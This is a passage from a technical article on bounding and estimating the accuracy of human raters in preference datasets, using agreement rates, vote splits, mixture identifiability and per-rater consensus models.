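Clustered errors can also do more damage than evenly spread ones when the labels are used for training. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) examines a model that learns to pick one of several options for a message. The paper interpolates between training runs with different amounts of label noise to estimate how much accuracy the model loses when 3.5% of the labels are wrong. The loss was about 0.1 points when the errors were spread evenly over the options and about 1.3 points when they always went to an easily confused option. Those labels were not human preferences, but the result is a reason to ask where the errors fall as well as how many there are.

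### Bounds on average accuracy

Without the assumptions of equal difficulty and uniform errors, the agreement rate no longer gives a single accuracy. It still gives a range, provided the best candidate is the modal choice in every comparison. The modal choice is the candidate that raters of this kind would pick most often if very many of them voted. Under that condition,

a ≤ average accuracy ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K)√S.

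The lower end is simply the agreement rate, and the upper end is the basic formula's estimate.

To prove the lower bound, take one comparison and write c₁, c₂, …, c_K for the probabilities with which raters choose each candidate, where c₁ belongs to the best. Two raters agree with probability c₁² + c₂² + … + c_K². Since c₁ is the largest of these probabilities, each square c_j² is at most c_j × c₁. Adding up,

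c₁² + … + c_K² ≤ c₁(c₁ + … + c_K) = c₁,

because the probabilities sum to 1. Agreement on each comparison is therefore no higher than accuracy on that comparison, and the same must hold for the averages. Put differently, whatever the first rater picked, the second rater is at least as likely to pick the most popular candidate as to match the first.

The upper bound combines the two biases already described. Errors that gather on one candidate can only add agreement, so on each comparison

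c₁² + … + c_K² ≥ c₁² + (1 − c₁)²/(K − 1).

After rescaling, this means chance-corrected agreement on a comparison is at least q², where q is competence on that comparison. Averaging over the dataset shows that S is at least the average of q², which is at least (average q)² by Jensen's inequality. Average competence is therefore at most √S.

The lower bound holds only if the best candidate is always the most common choice, because raters who mostly favor the same wrong answer can agree far more often than they are right. The upper bound does not need this assumption.

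The agreement rate alone cannot narrow this range, because average accuracy can lie at either end. It reaches the upper end when all six assumptions hold, and the lower end when raters are unanimous and correct on some comparisons and guess at random on the rest. The width of the range is (1 − 1/K)(√S − S). It is greatest when S is 0.25, at 12.5 percentage points with two candidates and almost 19 with four.

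The following ranges are new calculations from the agreement rates that Ziegler and colleagues and the InstructGPT team published.

| Who voted | Task | Lower bound (a) | Upper bound (basic formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Sentiment, best of four | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Raters | TL;DR, best of four | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Two authors | Sentiment, best of four | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Two authors | TL;DR, best of four | 0.61 | 0.77 |
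| InstructGPT raters | Two responses | 0.73 | 0.84 |

For the best-of-four raters, the ranges are close to their maximum width. Raters on the sentiment task may have found the best continuation in anywhere from fewer than two in five queries to well over half. Allowing two standard errors for sampling in the agreement rate widens the sentiment range to 0.34–0.61 and the other range to 0.42–0.68.

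The ranges also weaken one of the earlier comparisons. On sentiment, the authors' lower bound is still above the raters' upper bound, though only by about one standard error. On TL;DR the two ranges overlap, so the authors may have been no more accurate than the raters, with difficulty varying across the queries in a different way for each group. That seems unlikely because both groups judged the same queries, but the agreement rates do not rule it out.

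### The same bound in machine learning

These inequalities are a version of a result that Cover and Hart proved in 1967 about nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label a new item by copying the label of the most similar item in their training data. With unlimited data, the most similar item is practically identical to the new one, so its label amounts to a second, independent vote on the same item. The classifier then errs when the two votes differ, which happens at a rate of 1 − a.

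Cover and Hart compared this error rate with the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) define the Bayes error in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* as one minus the probability of the most likely label, averaged over items. If the most likely label for each item is the right one, the Bayes error equals one minus the average accuracy of a single vote.

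*Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) gives the result for any number of labels L. With R* for the Bayes error and R_NN for the nearest-neighbor error,

R* ≤ R_NN ≤ R*(2 − (L/(L − 1))R*).

Replacing R* with 1 − p, R_NN with 1 − a and L with K turns this inequality into the two bounds on rater accuracy. The paper itself uses the inequality to find out how well an eavesdropper could possibly guess which web page someone is visiting from the pattern of their encrypted traffic. It solves the right-hand side for R*, which gives the basic formula in terms of errors, and treats the result as the minimum error for any attacker using the same features.

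Cover and Hart's proof placed some conditions on the data. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) removed them for two labels and numerical data, with a short proof that uses Jensen's inequality in the same way. Rater votes are an easier case because the second rater judges the same comparison rather than a similar one. The bounds therefore hold with finite data, apart from sampling error in *a*.

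In this literature, the basic formula gives a limit on accuracy rather than an estimate. Renggli and colleagues tested several ways of bounding the Bayes error on six image and text datasets with known amounts of added label noise. The formula, applied to nearest-neighbor errors, was consistently among the better lower bounds on error. With several votes per item, researchers can do more than count agreeing pairs. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the Bayes error for two labels directly from each label's probability on each item, though it also shows that noise in those probabilities generally biases the estimate.

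### Why differences between raters matter less

Differences between raters do not cause the same bias as differences between comparisons, as long as raters are assigned to comparisons at random.

Two votes on the same comparison share its difficulty, so competence on that comparison is multiplied by itself. The votes come from two different raters, however, so one rater's competence is multiplied by another's. Suppose there are n raters with competences q₁ to q_n, and the other assumptions hold. Chance-corrected agreement between two of them is the product of their competences, as in the consensus model from anthropology. If every pair of raters votes together equally often, the average over pairs is

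S = (average q)² − (variance of q)/n,

where the variance is the usual sample variance, with n − 1 in the denominator. The correction is negative because the average leaves out each rater's product with themselves, and those squares are the terms that would have raised it. It shrinks as the pool grows.

In the earlier four-candidate example, half of a large pool was right 85% of the time and half 55%, and the estimate matched the true average of 70%. With only ten raters, five of each kind, S falls from 0.36 to 0.356 and the estimate falls to 69.7%. Even with one rater of each kind, the estimate is 67.4%.

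If the same gap were between comparisons instead, with everyone right 85% of the time on half of them and 55% on the other half, the estimate would be 72.4%. Collecting more data would not reduce that bias.

This result requires raters to be assigned at random. If a vendor sends some batches to an experienced team and others to beginners, two votes on the same comparison always come from raters of similar skill. Differences in skill then affect the votes in the same way as differences in difficulty, and the estimate is again 72.4%. A developer who has the rater identities can check for this by looking at which raters tend to vote on the same comparisons. The estimate also depends on how many votes each rater casts. If the most active raters are the least accurate, it describes the accuracy of the average vote, which is lower than that of the average rater.

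### Quality gaps and sharpness

The choice models used to train reward models explain why comparisons differ in difficulty and why errors gather on certain candidates. Suppose that each candidate has a true quality r by the stated standard. The formula for best-of-K choices then needs one more number, a sharpness parameter β:

P(rater picks candidate j) = exp(βr_j) / (exp(βr₁) + … + exp(βr_K)).

At β = 0 raters choose at random. As β grows they pick the best candidate more and more reliably. With two candidates whose qualities differ by a gap d, accuracy is

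p = 1/(1 + exp(−βd)).

A rater with a constant β would be right 55% of the time when βd is 0.2 and 95% of the time when it is 2.9. Equally careful raters could therefore have produced the uneven dataset at the start if the gap was about fifteen times as wide in some pairs as in others.

With more candidates, the same formula concentrates errors on strong runners-up. For example, if three candidates have qualities 3, 2.5 and 0 and raters have β = 1, dividing each exponential by the largest gives weights of 1, 0.607 and 0.050, which sum to 1.656. The choice probabilities are therefore 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, and more than nine in ten errors go to the runner-up. Two raters agree 50% of the time, so the basic formula estimates their accuracy as 0.67 when it is actually 0.60.

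If a second poor response of quality 0 replaces the runner-up, the same raters' accuracy rises to 0.91, and the two poor responses share the errors equally. In a dataset split evenly between the two kinds of comparison, the average accuracy is 0.76, the agreement rate is 0.67, and the basic formula gives 0.80. The true average is therefore about two thirds of the way from the agreement rate to the formula's estimate.

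Sharper raters make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors go to the same wrong answer. If β doubles to 2, accuracy in the comparison with the strong runner-up rises from 0.60 to 0.73, and more than 99% of the remaining errors are votes for the runner-up.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, calculated average accuracy for pairs of responses sampled from one model, assuming that the qualities of its responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. The answer depends on β and the spread of the qualities only through their product. The table below adds the agreement rate that such raters would produce and the estimate from the basic formula. (Sun and colleagues list their accuracies against the variance of a single response's quality. Recalculating them shows that they belong to the variance of the gap between two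 responses, which is twice as large, so the table uses that.)

| β² × variance of the gap | Average accuracy | Agreement rate | Basic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.587 | 0.708 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.637 | 0.762 |
| 4 | 0.778 | 0.697 | 0.814 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.779 | 0.874 |

The basic formula overestimates accuracy by between three and four points in all four rows. This is a more realistic guide to the bias from uneven difficulty than the seven points in the opening example, which had only very easy and very hard comparisons.

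Accuracy therefore also depends on both the raters and the comparisons. Sun and colleagues point out that a developer can improve it by finding better raters or showing them more varied responses. They suggest comparing responses to different prompts, because that widens the average gap between the responses. Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, note that pairs of similar outputs were a large part of their training, since the candidates usually came from a single model. An accuracy figure from one set of comparisons is not a reliable estimate for another set whose candidates are more or less alike.

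### What a fitted β adds

Fitting β can turn the range of possible accuracies into a single estimate, but that estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of gaps between responses. For the InstructGPT raters, who agreed 72.6% of the time, the range is 0.73 to 0.84. If the gaps were normally distributed, their accuracy would be about 0.80. If 45% of the pairs were obvious and the rest were coin tosses, it would be 0.73.

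A developer who has quality scores from a source other than the votes, such as expert ratings, does not need to guess the distribution. The developer can search for the value of β that makes the recorded votes most probable, then use it to calculate an accuracy for each comparison from its gap. The same β can also predict how accurate the raters would be on new comparisons with known gaps.

Without outside scores, β has no meaning, because doubling β and halving all the qualities leaves every choice probability unchanged. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model needs some normalization before its parameters can be interpreted. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the original model's outputs. That fixes the units, but a β in those units cannot be compared with one from a dataset whose responses vary more or less in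 quality.

The fit also depends on the shape of the curve. Sun and colleagues give one set of conditions under which the curve would be exactly right: each response has a fixed quality, each rater perceives that quality with a personal bias and picks the response that seems better, and the difference between the biases is drawn afresh for every pair from a logistic distribution. A normal distribution would give a slightly different curve, known as the Thurstone model. Drawing the biases afresh excludes lasting habits, such as a taste for long answers. Using a single β also assumes that a given gap in quality is equally easy to see in a poem and in a piece of code.

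Any positive β makes the highest-quality candidate the most likely choice in every comparison. Anyone who takes the qualities from a reward model fitted to the same votes therefore assumes that the raters' favorite is the best response. A high β then means only that raters pick that favorite consistently.

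## Using the whole vote split instead of pairs

An agreement rate discards much of the information in five votes. For example, two comparisons that both split 3-2 contain eight agreeing pairs of votes, and so do one that splits 4-1 and one that splits 2-2-1. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, although the second case looks much more like one easy question and one hard one. Counting how often each split occurs preserves this difference. The counts can show that the basic model is wrong and can narrow the range of possible accuracies.

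### The six splits of five votes

Five votes over four candidates can split in six ways. Under the basic model, a rater picks the best candidate with probability p and each wrong one with probability w = (1 − p)/3. The probability of a split is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of producing it. In a 4-1 split where the best candidate gets four votes, any of the five raters can cast the other vote, and it can go to any of the three wrong candidates, so this case contributes 5 × 3 × p⁴w. The terms in which a wrong candidate gets four votes are much smaller.

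| Split | Probability | At p = 0.65 | Agreeing pairs out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | p⁵ + 3w⁵ | 11.6% | 10 |
| 4-1 | 15p⁴w + 15pw⁴ + 30w⁵ | 31.5% | 6 |
| 3-2 | 30p³w² + 30p²w³ + 60w⁵ | 13.4% | 4 |
| 3-1-1 | 60p³w² + 120pw⁴ + 60w⁵ | 24.0% | 3 |
| 2-2-1 | 180p²w³ + 90pw⁴ + 90w⁵ | 13.4% | 2 |
| 2-1-1-1 | 60p²w³ + 180pw⁴ | 6.2% | 1 |

Weighting the agreeing pairs by these probabilities gives an agreement rate of 46.3%, the same rate the basic formula gives for p = 0.65. Under this model, all five raters would choose the same wrong candidate in only about one comparison in 15,000.

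### Fitting the model and testing the fit

To estimate p from the splits, count how many comparisons n_s produced each split s, and find the p that makes those counts most probable. This means maximizing

n₁ ln P₁(p) + n₂ ln P₂(p) + … + n₆ ln P₆(p),

where P_s(p) is the probability of split s from the table. A computer can simply try every p from 0.25 to 1 in small steps.

If the basic model is true, this fit is hardly better than the agreement rate. With 1,000 comparisons and p = 0.65, its standard error is 0.72 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for the estimate from pairs. The counts are useful mainly because they can reveal when the model is false.

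The table below compares three invented datasets in which two raters agree about 46% of the time. The first follows the basic model. In the second, raters are right 80% of the time on half of the comparisons and 38% of the time on the other half, with errors spread evenly over the wrong candidates. In the third, one wrong candidate in every comparison attracts most of the errors, and raters choose the four candidates with probabilities 0.57, 0.37, 0.03 and 0.03.

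| Split | Basic model | Uneven difficulty | Tempting runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.6% | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| 4-1 | 31.5% | 24.8% | 28.6% |
| 3-2 | 13.4% | 10.3% | 42.3% |
| 3-1-1 | 24.0% | 19.2% | 12.1% |
| 2-2-1 | 13.4% | 18.1% | 9.2% |
| 2-1-1-1 | 6.2% | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| True accuracy | 65% | 59% | 57% |

The basic formula gives 65% in all three cases, but the splits differ. Uneven difficulty produces more unanimous comparisons than the basic model predicts, from the easy half, and more scattered ones, from the hard half. A strong runner-up changes the ratio of 3-2 to 3-1-1 splits. Under the basic model, 3-1-1 is nearly twice as common as 3-2, because two stray votes usually land on different candidates. A strong runner-up usually draws both stray votes, so 3-2 becomes the more common split.

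A chi-squared test measures whether such differences are larger than chance would produce. For each split, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the six results. With six splits and one fitted parameter, the total would exceed 9.5 by chance only 5% of the time. For 1,000 comparisons from the uneven dataset, the total would be about 100. The best-fitting p would be 0.64, so the likelihood fit would still be five points too high, but the test would show that the model didn't fit the data.

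The test cannot distinguish uneven difficulty from errors that raters share, because both can produce too many unanimous votes. Suppose the 80% favorite is a wrong candidate on a quarter of the easy comparisons. Every split would be as common as before, but accuracy would fall from 59% to 50%.

Han and colleagues ran a simulation-based version of this test on their dental X-ray and sentence data. Their X-ray results are a reason not to choose a model only by how well it predicts. The model that best predicted held-out votes failed the test on vote counts (p < 0.001), while a model with a worse predictive score passed.

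### What the fourth vote adds

With two candidates, the splits can also narrow the range for average accuracy. The accuracy on a comparison is (1 + d)/2, where d is the probability of picking the best candidate minus the probability of picking the other. This difference is the same as competence when K = 2.

Two raters agree with probability (1 + d²)/2, and three are unanimous with probability (1 + 3d²)/4. Neither formula contains anything but d², so a third vote makes the estimate more precise without revealing a new quantity. For five votes the probabilities are

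- 5-0: (1 + 10d² + 5d⁴)/16
- 4-1: 5(1 + 2d² − 3d⁴)/16
- 3-2: 5(1 − 2d² + d⁴)/8

and d⁴ appears. It appears with four votes too, where a 3-1 split has probability (1 − d⁴)/2. Odd powers never appear, because swapping the best and worst candidates turns d into −d and leaves every split as likely as before.

Over a whole dataset, the split frequencies therefore give two averages. Call the average of d² M₂ and the average of d⁴ M₄. If f₅₀, f₄₁ and f₃₂ are the fractions of comparisons with each split, then

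M₂ = f₅₀ + 0.2f₄₁ − 0.2f₃₂

M₄ = f₅₀ − 0.6f₄₁ + 0.2f₃₂.

The coefficients come from counting subsets of the votes. Of the ten pairs in a 4-1 split, six agree and four disagree, which gives (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. For M₄, the subsets are the five groups of four votes. A group scores +1 if each candidate has an even number of votes in it and −1 otherwise. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) estimates the average powers of unknown coin biases in much the same way, by averaging over all subsets of the tosses.

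In the earlier invented dataset, accuracy is 0.95 on one half (d = 0.9) and 0.55 on the other (d = 0.1). It would produce 42.1% unanimous splits, 26.1% splits of 4-1 and 31.8% of 3-2, so M₂ = 0.41 and M₄ = 0.3281. From M₂ alone, average accuracy could lie between 0.705 and 0.820, and adding M₄ narrows that range at both ends.

For the lower end, assume that d is never negative, which means that the best candidate is the modal choice in every comparison. Let c = √(M₄/M₂). Then

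d(d − c)²(d + 2c) ≥ 0,

because no factor is negative. Multiplied out, this is d⁴ − 3c²d² + 2c³d ≥ 0. Averaging over all comparisons and replacing M₄ with c²M₂ leaves

average d ≥ M₂/c.

For the upper end, let r = √((M₂ − M₄)/(1 − M₂)) and use

(d − r)²(1 − d)(d + 1 + 2r) ≥ 0.

The cubic terms cancel when this is multiplied out, so averaging again leaves only M₂, M₄ and the average of d. After substituting for M₄,

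average d ≤ (M₂ + r)/(1 + r).

In the example, c is 0.895 and r is 0.373, so the average d lies between 0.458 and 0.570. Average accuracy is therefore between 0.729 and 0.785, and the true value is 0.75. This range is half as wide as the one from pairs.

As with the bounds from pairs, only the lower one requires that d is never negative.

Estimates of M₂ and M₄ from real data have sampling errors, and bootstrapping whole comparisons can measure the resulting uncertainty in both ends of the range. Sometimes the estimate of M₄ is smaller than that of M₂², which is impossible for the true values under any mixture of easy and hard comparisons. This is usually due to chance in small samples, but in a large sample it would suggest that something else affected the splits, such as large differences in accuracy between raters.

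### Why the average is still not fixed

Average accuracy depends on the average of d, and the splits give only averages of d² and d⁴. Many datasets share those two averages. These three would all produce the 42.1%, 26.1% and 31.8% of the example, apart from rounding:

| Composition of the dataset | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 51% of comparisons at 94.7% accuracy, 49% coin tosses | 0.729 |
| Half at 95%, half at 55% | 0.750 |
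| 31% at 100%, 69% at 68.6% | 0.785 |

Even a million comparisons with five votes each would not show which one was real. Average accuracy reaches the two ends of the range in the top and bottom rows.

Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1960s, when Frederic Lord wanted to know how ability was distributed among people who had each taken a short test. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a likelihood fit that allows any distribution of ability, or here of difficulty. The fit always yields a single best set of split frequencies, but many distributions can produce that set. Tian and colleagues proved that with t votes on each item, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t) for the distribution as a whole, however many items there are. The error is how far the estimated probabilities would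 have to shift, on average, to match the true distribution, so the limit for five votes is five percentage points.

More votes per comparison help. Six or seven would also reveal the average of d⁶, which would narrow the range in the example to 0.730–0.750. Eight would reduce it to a single value, but only because the example has just two levels of difficulty.

If comparisons fall into a limited number of types, each with its own probabilities of choosing each candidate, the types can be recovered given enough votes per comparison. A mixture of types is identifiable if no other mixture with as few types would produce the same distribution of votes. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, proved that 2m − 1 votes per comparison are always enough to identify a mixture of m types, and that 2m − 2 sometimes are not. This holds for any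 number of candidates. For two candidates, *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) gives a simple counting argument for the requirement. With five votes, the first candidate can receive anywhere from zero to five, and because these six frequencies sum to one, five of them are independent. Three types have five unknowns, which are three probabilities and two shares of the dataset. Four types would have seven unknowns, too many for five frequencies to determine.

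Three votes are therefore enough for two types and five votes for three, but one level of accuracy counts as two types if the best candidate is sometimes listed first and sometimes second. A 95% accuracy, for example, then gives one type with a 95% chance of a vote for the first candidate and one with a 5% chance. In that case the example dataset has four types, and the general rule requires seven votes. Six are enough if the best candidate is equally often in each position, because the averages of d², d⁴ and d⁶ then determine the three unknowns: two levels of difficulty and the share of one of them.

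These counts assume the number of types is known. *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2016) shows that 2m votes also rule out every mixture with more types, so eight votes are enough in the example without any assumption about the number of difficulty levels.

Three votes can be enough if the types are linearly independent, meaning that no type's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) traces this result to work from 2009. With four candidates, at most four types can be linearly independent. The basic model has exactly four, one for each position of the best candidate. Adding a second level of difficulty brings the total to eight, so the result no longer applies.

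Datasets with enough votes for these methods are rare. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar different language models' answers are, collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of responses. Zhang and colleagues have at least ten votes on each of thousands of four-candidate comparisons, but a model wrote most of the candidates to represent different values, so scattered votes may simply reflect differences in taste. Even if votes identify every type exactly, they show only which candidate raters favor in each type.

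### The winning share is not an accuracy

One shortcut is to average the winning candidate's share of the votes across comparisons, so a 4-1 split counts as 80% accuracy and a 3-2 split as 60%. This seems to measure accuracy directly if the best candidate is always the most common choice.

It gives much too high a figure for small groups of raters, because some candidate has to win even when everyone guesses. Five raters who toss coins between two candidates split 5-0 in 2 of 32 cases, 4-1 in 10 and 3-2 in 20. Their average winning share is

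(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6)/32 = 0.69,

although their accuracy is 0.50. With four candidates, five random raters have an average winning share of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.25. For the dataset with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.55, the shortcut gives 0.82, the same as the basic formula and seven points too high.

The bias arises when the same votes both choose the winner and measure its support, so the vote share of a response chosen in advance does not have it. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates the proportion of people who prefer response B from the fraction of votes for B, and proves that this estimate is right on average for any number of votes.

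*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) works out the size of this bias for two options. The average winning share never understates accuracy. With m votes per item, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m on clear-cut items but only 1/√m on near-ties, so the shortcut is safest where accuracy is hardly in doubt. For example, 25 raters tossing coins would have an average winning share of 0.58, although their accuracy is 0.5. Ushio and colleagues show that the bias is below 0.3 percentage points in an image dataset with about 50 votes per image and hardly any ambiguous images.

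*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* proves that the estimate becomes unbiased if a source other than the votes shows which option most people would choose. Without such a source, it is better to calculate M₂ and M₄. Some papers already publish the necessary counts as a chart of winning shares. For example, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) plots the majority's share for four preference datasets, though in one of them the "annotators" are reward models.

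### Five designers per pair

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) use the winning share as a measure of human accuracy in a dataset of graphic design preferences. They hired two panels of five professional designers to compare posters, logos and other designs made by four image generators. The designers judged nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony, with 80 prompts for each. Each prompt has four images and therefore six pairs, for a total of 4,320 pairs with five votes each.

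To estimate how well a model could be expected to predict the panel, Zhu and colleagues wanted to measure one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. They call this the leave-one-out ceiling and report it as 0.741. But their formula gives the average winning share, which is the larger number of votes divided by five, so each designer's own vote helps to decide the majority. Designers who voted by coin toss would score 0.6875 on this measure, based on the probabilities in the paper's appendix, although one of its tables gives 0.625 for random raters.

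The paper also reports how often each split occurred, so the figure can be recalculated. The five designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4-1 on 36.1% and 3-2 on 46.6%. In a 4-1 split, the four majority designers each match the other four's verdict and the dissenter does not, which gives 0.8. In a 3-2 split, each of the three majority designers faces a 2-2 tie among the others, worth half a match, and the two minority designers are outvoted. That gives 0.3 instead of 0.6. The true leave-one-out figure is therefore

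0.173 + 0.8 × 0.361 + 0.3 × 0.466 = 0.60.

By a similar calculation, another designer of the same kind would agree with a full panel's majority vote 61–62% of the time, about as often as the best model that Zhu and colleagues trained (61.1%).

The same counts give a range for the designers' accuracy. Unanimous pairs count as full agreement, 4-1 splits as 0.6 and 3-2 splits as 0.4, so the agreement rate is

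0.173 + 0.6 × 0.361 + 0.4 × 0.466 = 0.576.

From pairs alone, average accuracy is between 0.576 and 0.695. The full splits give M₂ = 0.152 and M₄ = 0.050, which narrow the range to 0.633–0.685. Apart from sampling error, the reported 0.741 is higher than these splits allow. The lower bound needs no further assumption, because the correct choice here is by definition the image that most designers of this kind would prefer.

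The sampling errors are hard to calculate from published totals because the six pairs for a prompt come from the same four images and the same designers' rankings, so they are not independent. Treating all 4,320 pairs as independent would give a standard error of about one percentage point at the lower end of the range and half a point at the upper end, but the correct errors are probably larger. They could be calculated by resampling whole prompts from the released data.

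The same problem affects the test of fit. A basic model with accuracy 0.695 predicts that 16.5% of pairs will be unanimous, 38.6% will split 4-1 and 44.9% will split 3-2. The real data have slightly more unanimous pairs and 3-2 splits, and fewer 4-1 splits, as uneven difficulty or shared errors would produce. Treating the pairs as independent gives a chi-squared statistic of about 11, whereas chance alone would produce a value above 3.8 only 5% of the time. But if the six pairs for each prompt carried only as much information as one pair, the statistic would be below 2. The misfit could then be due to chance, and the test could not rule out the basic model's accuracy of 0.695.

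## Estimating each rater's accuracy separately

Vote splits don't show who cast each vote. Some datasets, including MultiPref, record an identity for every rater, which lets a developer estimate each person's accuracy instead of one average for the whole pool. Individual estimates help developers find raters who are guessing, break tied votes, and see whether a few inaccurate raters cast most of the votes.

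### Three raters

In the consensus model from anthropology, the chance-corrected agreement between raters i and j is the product of their competences, S_ij = q_i q_j. One pair of raters gives one equation with two unknowns. Adding a third rater, k, gives three equations with three unknowns, and the solution is

q_i² = S_ij × S_ik / S_jk.

The competences of j and k appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel.

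For example, suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla all vote on the same large set of four-candidate comparisons and agree at these invented rates:

| Pair | Agreement rate | S |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Ana and Carla | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.43 | 0.24 |

Ana's squared competence is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so Ana's competence is 0.8 and Ana's accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 85%. The same calculation gives 70% for Ben and 55% for Carla.

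The square root can again be positive or negative, but now we can use the agreement between pairs to help determine the sign. If Carla had misread the instructions and did worse than chance, she would agree with Ana and Ben less often than chance, while Ana and Ben would still agree with each other more often than chance. To conclude that Carla is the one doing worse than chance, we would only have to assume that most of the raters do better than chance.

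The formula becomes unreliable when the other two raters are weak, because it divides by their agreement. Suppose Ben and Carla were each right only 40% of the time. Their S would be 0.04, with a standard error of 0.03 over 400 shared comparisons. If sampling error raised S to 0.07, the estimate of Ana's accuracy would fall from 85% to 70%. If it lowered S to 0.01, Ana's estimated competence would be 1.6, which is impossible.

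### Many raters at once

With more raters, there are more equations than unknowns. Ten raters form 45 pairs, each giving one equation, but have only ten competences. Romney and colleagues choose the competences that minimize the sum of squared differences, over all pairs, between the product of the two raters' competences and the observed value of S. Statisticians call this factor analysis with one factor.

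To show that it can work with few people, they picked two strong and two weak students from the 41 who took their general knowledge test:

| Student | Competence from the four students' matches | From all 41 students' matches | From the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 29 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The three-rater formula would have done much worse on the same data. Student 5 belongs to three of the possible trios, and applying the formula to each trio's published match rates gives estimates of 0.99, 0.48 and 0.42 for that student's competence. Each match rate has a large sampling error because there are only 40 questions, and fitting all six pairs together reduces the effect of that error.

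Knowing each student's competence also helps recover the correct answers. These four students split two against two on ten of the 40 questions, so a majority vote could not decide those questions. Romney and colleagues gave the stronger students' answers more weight and got seven of the ten right.

The factor analysis also provides a check on the model. If only competence links the raters' answers, the first factor should be several times as large as the second. For the 41 students, the sizes of the first three factors (their eigenvalues) were 13.95, 2.71 and 2.28. If half the raters had followed a different standard from the rest, the second factor would probably have been large.

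There can be a single large factor even when some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose a hard comparison lowers everyone's competence by the same proportion. Then S_ij is still a product of two numbers, one for each rater, and a single factor still fits perfectly. But each competence estimate is too high by the same proportion, so the raters are ranked correctly but their accuracies are overestimated. In the earlier two-candidate dataset, where everyone was right 95% of the time on half of the comparisons and 55% on the other half, every competence would be estimated as 0.64 instead of 0.5, which is 28% too high.

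### Similarity to other raters

If only the ranking matters, a simpler measure may be enough: how often a rater agrees with everyone else, on average. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, analyzed this measure for choices between two options. If N raters err independently, the expected difference in similarity between raters i and j is

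(p_i − p_j) × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2p̄ − 1),

where p̄ is the average accuracy of the remaining raters. As long as p̄ is above one half, the more accurate rater is also the more similar one. Similarity differs less than accuracy does, though. Among ten raters, if the other eight are right 75% of the time, a gap of 20 points in accuracy produces a gap of only 9 points in similarity.

Kurvers and colleagues tested the idea on four datasets with known answers.

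| Task | People | Cases | Rank correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 101 | 155 | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer diagnosis | 40 | 108 | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical forecasts | 90 | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 | 1,000 | 0.84 |

They also selected people by similarity on some cases and measured those people's accuracy on others. In all four datasets, the selected people were more accurate than average. But on cases where most people were wrong, high similarity was not associated with high accuracy.

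Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019), in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, extended the result to many kinds of answers. They named it the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families, because good raters resemble each other while each bad rater errs in a different way. For multiple-choice questions, if rater i errs with probability f_i and the average rater errs with probability μ, the expected disagreement between rater i and the others is

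μ + (1 − (1 + θ)μ) × f_i.

Here θ is the probability that two raters who are both wrong have picked the same wrong answer. With four candidates and uniform errors, θ is 1/3, and similarity increases with accuracy whenever the average rater is right more than 25% of the time. If every wrong vote goes to the same candidate, θ is 1 and the threshold rises to 50%. On difficult best-of-four comparisons with a strong runner-up, the raters who agree most with the others could therefore be the least accurate.

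These results depend heavily on raters making errors independently. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery for Rank Aggregation*, a shorter paper by the same group, gives a guarantee for two-option questions without assuming independence. The guarantee is that raters who err less often than average can be separated from those who err more than three times as often as average. If the average rater is wrong 25% of the time, only raters who are wrong more than 75% of the time are guaranteed to be separated from the better-than-average ones.

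In most preference datasets, each pair of raters shares only a few comparisons, if any. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024) handles such gaps by averaging similarity over whatever labels the raters share. This can be unfair when raters have different partners. In the first example, Ben would have a similarity of 61% if paired only with Ana but 43% if paired only with Carla. Fitting the products q_i q_j avoids this problem because it accounts for each partner's competence.

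### An exact solution for three judges

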